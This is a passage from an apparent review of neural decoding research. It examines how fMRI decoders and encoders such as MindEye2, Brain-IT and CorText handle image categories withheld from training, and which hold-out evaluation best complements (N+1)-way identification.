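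Other people's recordings are not enough by themselves, since MindEye2 also learned from seven other people before the researchers adapted it to the target person. Training Brain-IT without the category in anyone's data would show how much of its success depends on the other participants' recordings.

The loss also depends on how different the withheld category is from the rest. Kim and colleagues repeated the experiment with 22 narrower categories, for example withholding giraffes but keeping other animals. The single-person version of MindEye2 kept 38% of its recall, compared with 21% when they withheld a broad category. Its relaxed score, which also counts related objects, fell only from 65.0% to 50.5%. The decoder often replaced the missing kind of object with a related one it had learned.

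### Synthetic brain recordings

Kim and colleagues recovered part of the loss without scanning anyone again. They used an encoder, a model that predicts brain activity from a picture. They trained it first on other people's recordings, then on the target person's recordings, which did not include the withheld category. The encoder then predicted that person's brain responses to the withheld photographs, and the researchers added these photographs and predicted responses to the decoder's training data.

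This restored about 78% of the lost recall for Brain-Diffuser, 55% for MindEye2 and 41% for Brain-IT. More data alone did not produce the gain. In tests on the first participant, correctly paired synthetic data restored 64% of the lost recall. The same number of synthetic pairs without the withheld category restored only 2%, and photographs of the category paired with predicted responses to other pictures restored 12%. In a separate test with animals, correct pairs restored 57%, but shuffling the predicted responses among the animal photographs reduced this to 3%.

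The encoder gets most of its information about the withheld category from DINOv2, a vision network trained on a large collection of pictures before the experiment. An encoder trained without anyone's recordings of the category still restored 41% of the lost recall, compared with 59% for one trained with other people's recordings of it. When the researchers replaced DINOv2 with an untrained network, the encoder was almost useless for animals.

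Decoders also rely on networks that have learned about animals, so that knowledge alone does not explain why encoders cope better. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to the stage at which each model uses that knowledge. An encoder starts from a picture, which the vision network already represents well, and only has to learn how the network's features relate to voxels. A decoder starts from brain activity and has to learn which patterns correspond to the animal part of the feature space. Without recordings of brain responses to animals, it has no examples from which to learn this.

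Synthetic data change what the test measures, because the withheld category is no longer new to the decoder. In (N+1)-way identification, the added photographs would count as training items, so the pool would have to include them. Still, the recovery shows that missing training examples caused much of the failure, and that the test recordings contain information the original decoders did not use. Real recordings of the category worked better than synthetic ones.

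The same study has some of the best evidence about individual items from a new category, although it concerns encoders. Kim and colleagues tested how often an encoder's predictions matched the right photograph among the withheld animal photographs. The first participant had seen 1,934 of these, so guessing would succeed about 0.05% of the time. An encoder trained without anyone's recordings for animal photographs succeeded 58% of the time. It must have captured a great deal about individual photographs, but what it captured could include their layout and background as well as the animals.

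### Describing withheld categories in words

*Brain-language fusion enables interactive neural readout and in-silico experimentation* (Bosch, Anthes and colleagues, 2025) describes CorText, which converts brain activity into inputs for a large language model that then captions the picture the participant saw or answers questions about it. For one participant in the Natural Scenes Dataset, the researchers trained three versions, one without photographs of zebras, one without surfers and one without airplanes.

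They then asked each version whether the person had seen a zebra, an airplane or a surfer, so chance was 33.3%. Between 6% and 11% of answers named none of the three. Excluding those, the version trained without zebras and the version trained without surfers were always right about the category left out of their training. The version trained without airplanes was right 58.3% of the time. The strength of this evidence depends on the number of trials. Guessing would do at least as well about 7% of the time with 12 trials, but only about 0.2% of the time with 36.

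A model could succeed by elimination, choosing "zebra" because the recording resembles neither of the two categories it knows. Bosch and colleagues therefore trained another version without any of the three categories, so that it had no familiar ones to rule out, and it also performed well. The cluster hold-out lacked this kind of check.

However, the choice was easy because the setting alone could identify the answer. Zebras usually stand on grass, surfers are in water and airplanes are often in the sky. When the researchers asked for a free description, the version trained without zebras called a zebra a horse or a giraffe, but often described the surroundings correctly. They had not expected it to use the word "zebra", because they had removed that word from the training captions. The descriptions are good evidence that the model recovers the general type of scene, but they also show it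 replacing a new category with a familiar one, as MindEye2 did.

The researchers chose which photographs to remove by searching captions for words such as "airplane". A photograph whose captions all said "jet" would have stayed in the training set, so this method can leak a category much as clusters can.

### Identifying synthetic images

Gratings, noise patterns and isolated words differ from natural photographs far more than zebras differ from horses. Gifford and colleagues used such images to test encoders trained on each person's 9,000 unique photographs from the Natural Scenes Dataset. Like Kay and colleagues, they compared the predicted response to each candidate image with the recorded response and reported the rank of the correct image.

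One pool held 64 synthetic images, eight from each of eight classes. Guessing would give the right image an average rank of 32.5, while an encoder that recognised only the class would give it an average of 4.5. A rank much better than 32.5 is therefore weak evidence that an encoder can identify the individual image. Some images in the same class are also nearly identical, such as gratings that differ only in the position of their stripes.

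The right image tended to rank lower when its class evoked brain responses further from those to natural photographs. The correlation between distance and rank was 0.65. After correcting for noise in the recordings, the encoders still explained about 13% of the variation in responses to spiral gratings, a distant class. They explained about 40% for altered natural scenes, such as line drawings and upside-down photographs, which is similar to their performance on ordinary photographs.

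A second pool contained 284 ordinary test photographs, 284 unusual natural photographs and 284 synthetic images, so guessing would give an average rank of 426.5. Gifford and colleagues chose the unusual photographs by sorting the brain responses into 15 clusters and withholding the most distant cluster from training. Identification was best for the ordinary photographs, worse for the unusual ones and worst for the synthetic images. Generalisation therefore declined gradually with distance from the training data.

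These results do not carry over directly to decoders. When Kim and colleagues withheld a category from training, their encoder kept 87% of its recall, while the decoder MindEye2 kept 22%. They measured the encoder's recall by turning its predicted brain activity into pictures with a decoder that had seen the category. They also caution that this compares two particular systems, not encoding and decoding in general. Neither of Gifford and colleagues' pools included training photographs, so their experiment also did not test whether training photographs would outrank the new images.

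### Which hold-out test should accompany (N+1)-way identification?

The best complement is a test that uses annotations to hold out concepts, because it tests new categories while keeping the person, scanner and dataset the same. Which score is used matters as much as which photographs are withheld.

| Test | Candidates | Chance | What a high score can hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| (N+1)-way identification, standard split | One new item and all training items | 1/(N + 1), or category-only chance | Failure on new categories |
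| Concept hold-out, pairwise identification | The true item and one other test item | 50% | Loss of the withheld category |
| Concept hold-out, category identification | Averages of the trained categories and the withheld one | 1 divided by the number of categories | Failure to tell items in the new category apart |
| Concept hold-out, identification within the category | The true item and other withheld items of its category | 1 divided by the number of items | Confusion of the new category with trained ones |
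| Concept hold-out, object recall | None | No fixed level; compare with false positives | Errors in everything except the type of object |

Category identification and identification within the category each make up for the other's main weakness, and a tester can run both on the same predictions. If animals were withheld, for example, each prediction would first have to be closer to the average animal than to the average of any trained category. The decoder would then have to pick the right photograph from the 266 test photographs that contain animals, where chance is about 0.4%. Object recall would also check whether success in the second step comes only from backgrounds.

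Concept hold-out takes much more computation than (N+1)-way identification on the standard split, because the tester must refit the decoder for every withheld category. It also can't make a category new to the whole system, because CLIP, DINOv2 and the language model in CorText had almost certainly learned about zebras already. It therefore tests whether the learned link between brain activity and features extends to the withheld category, which the features may already represent well.
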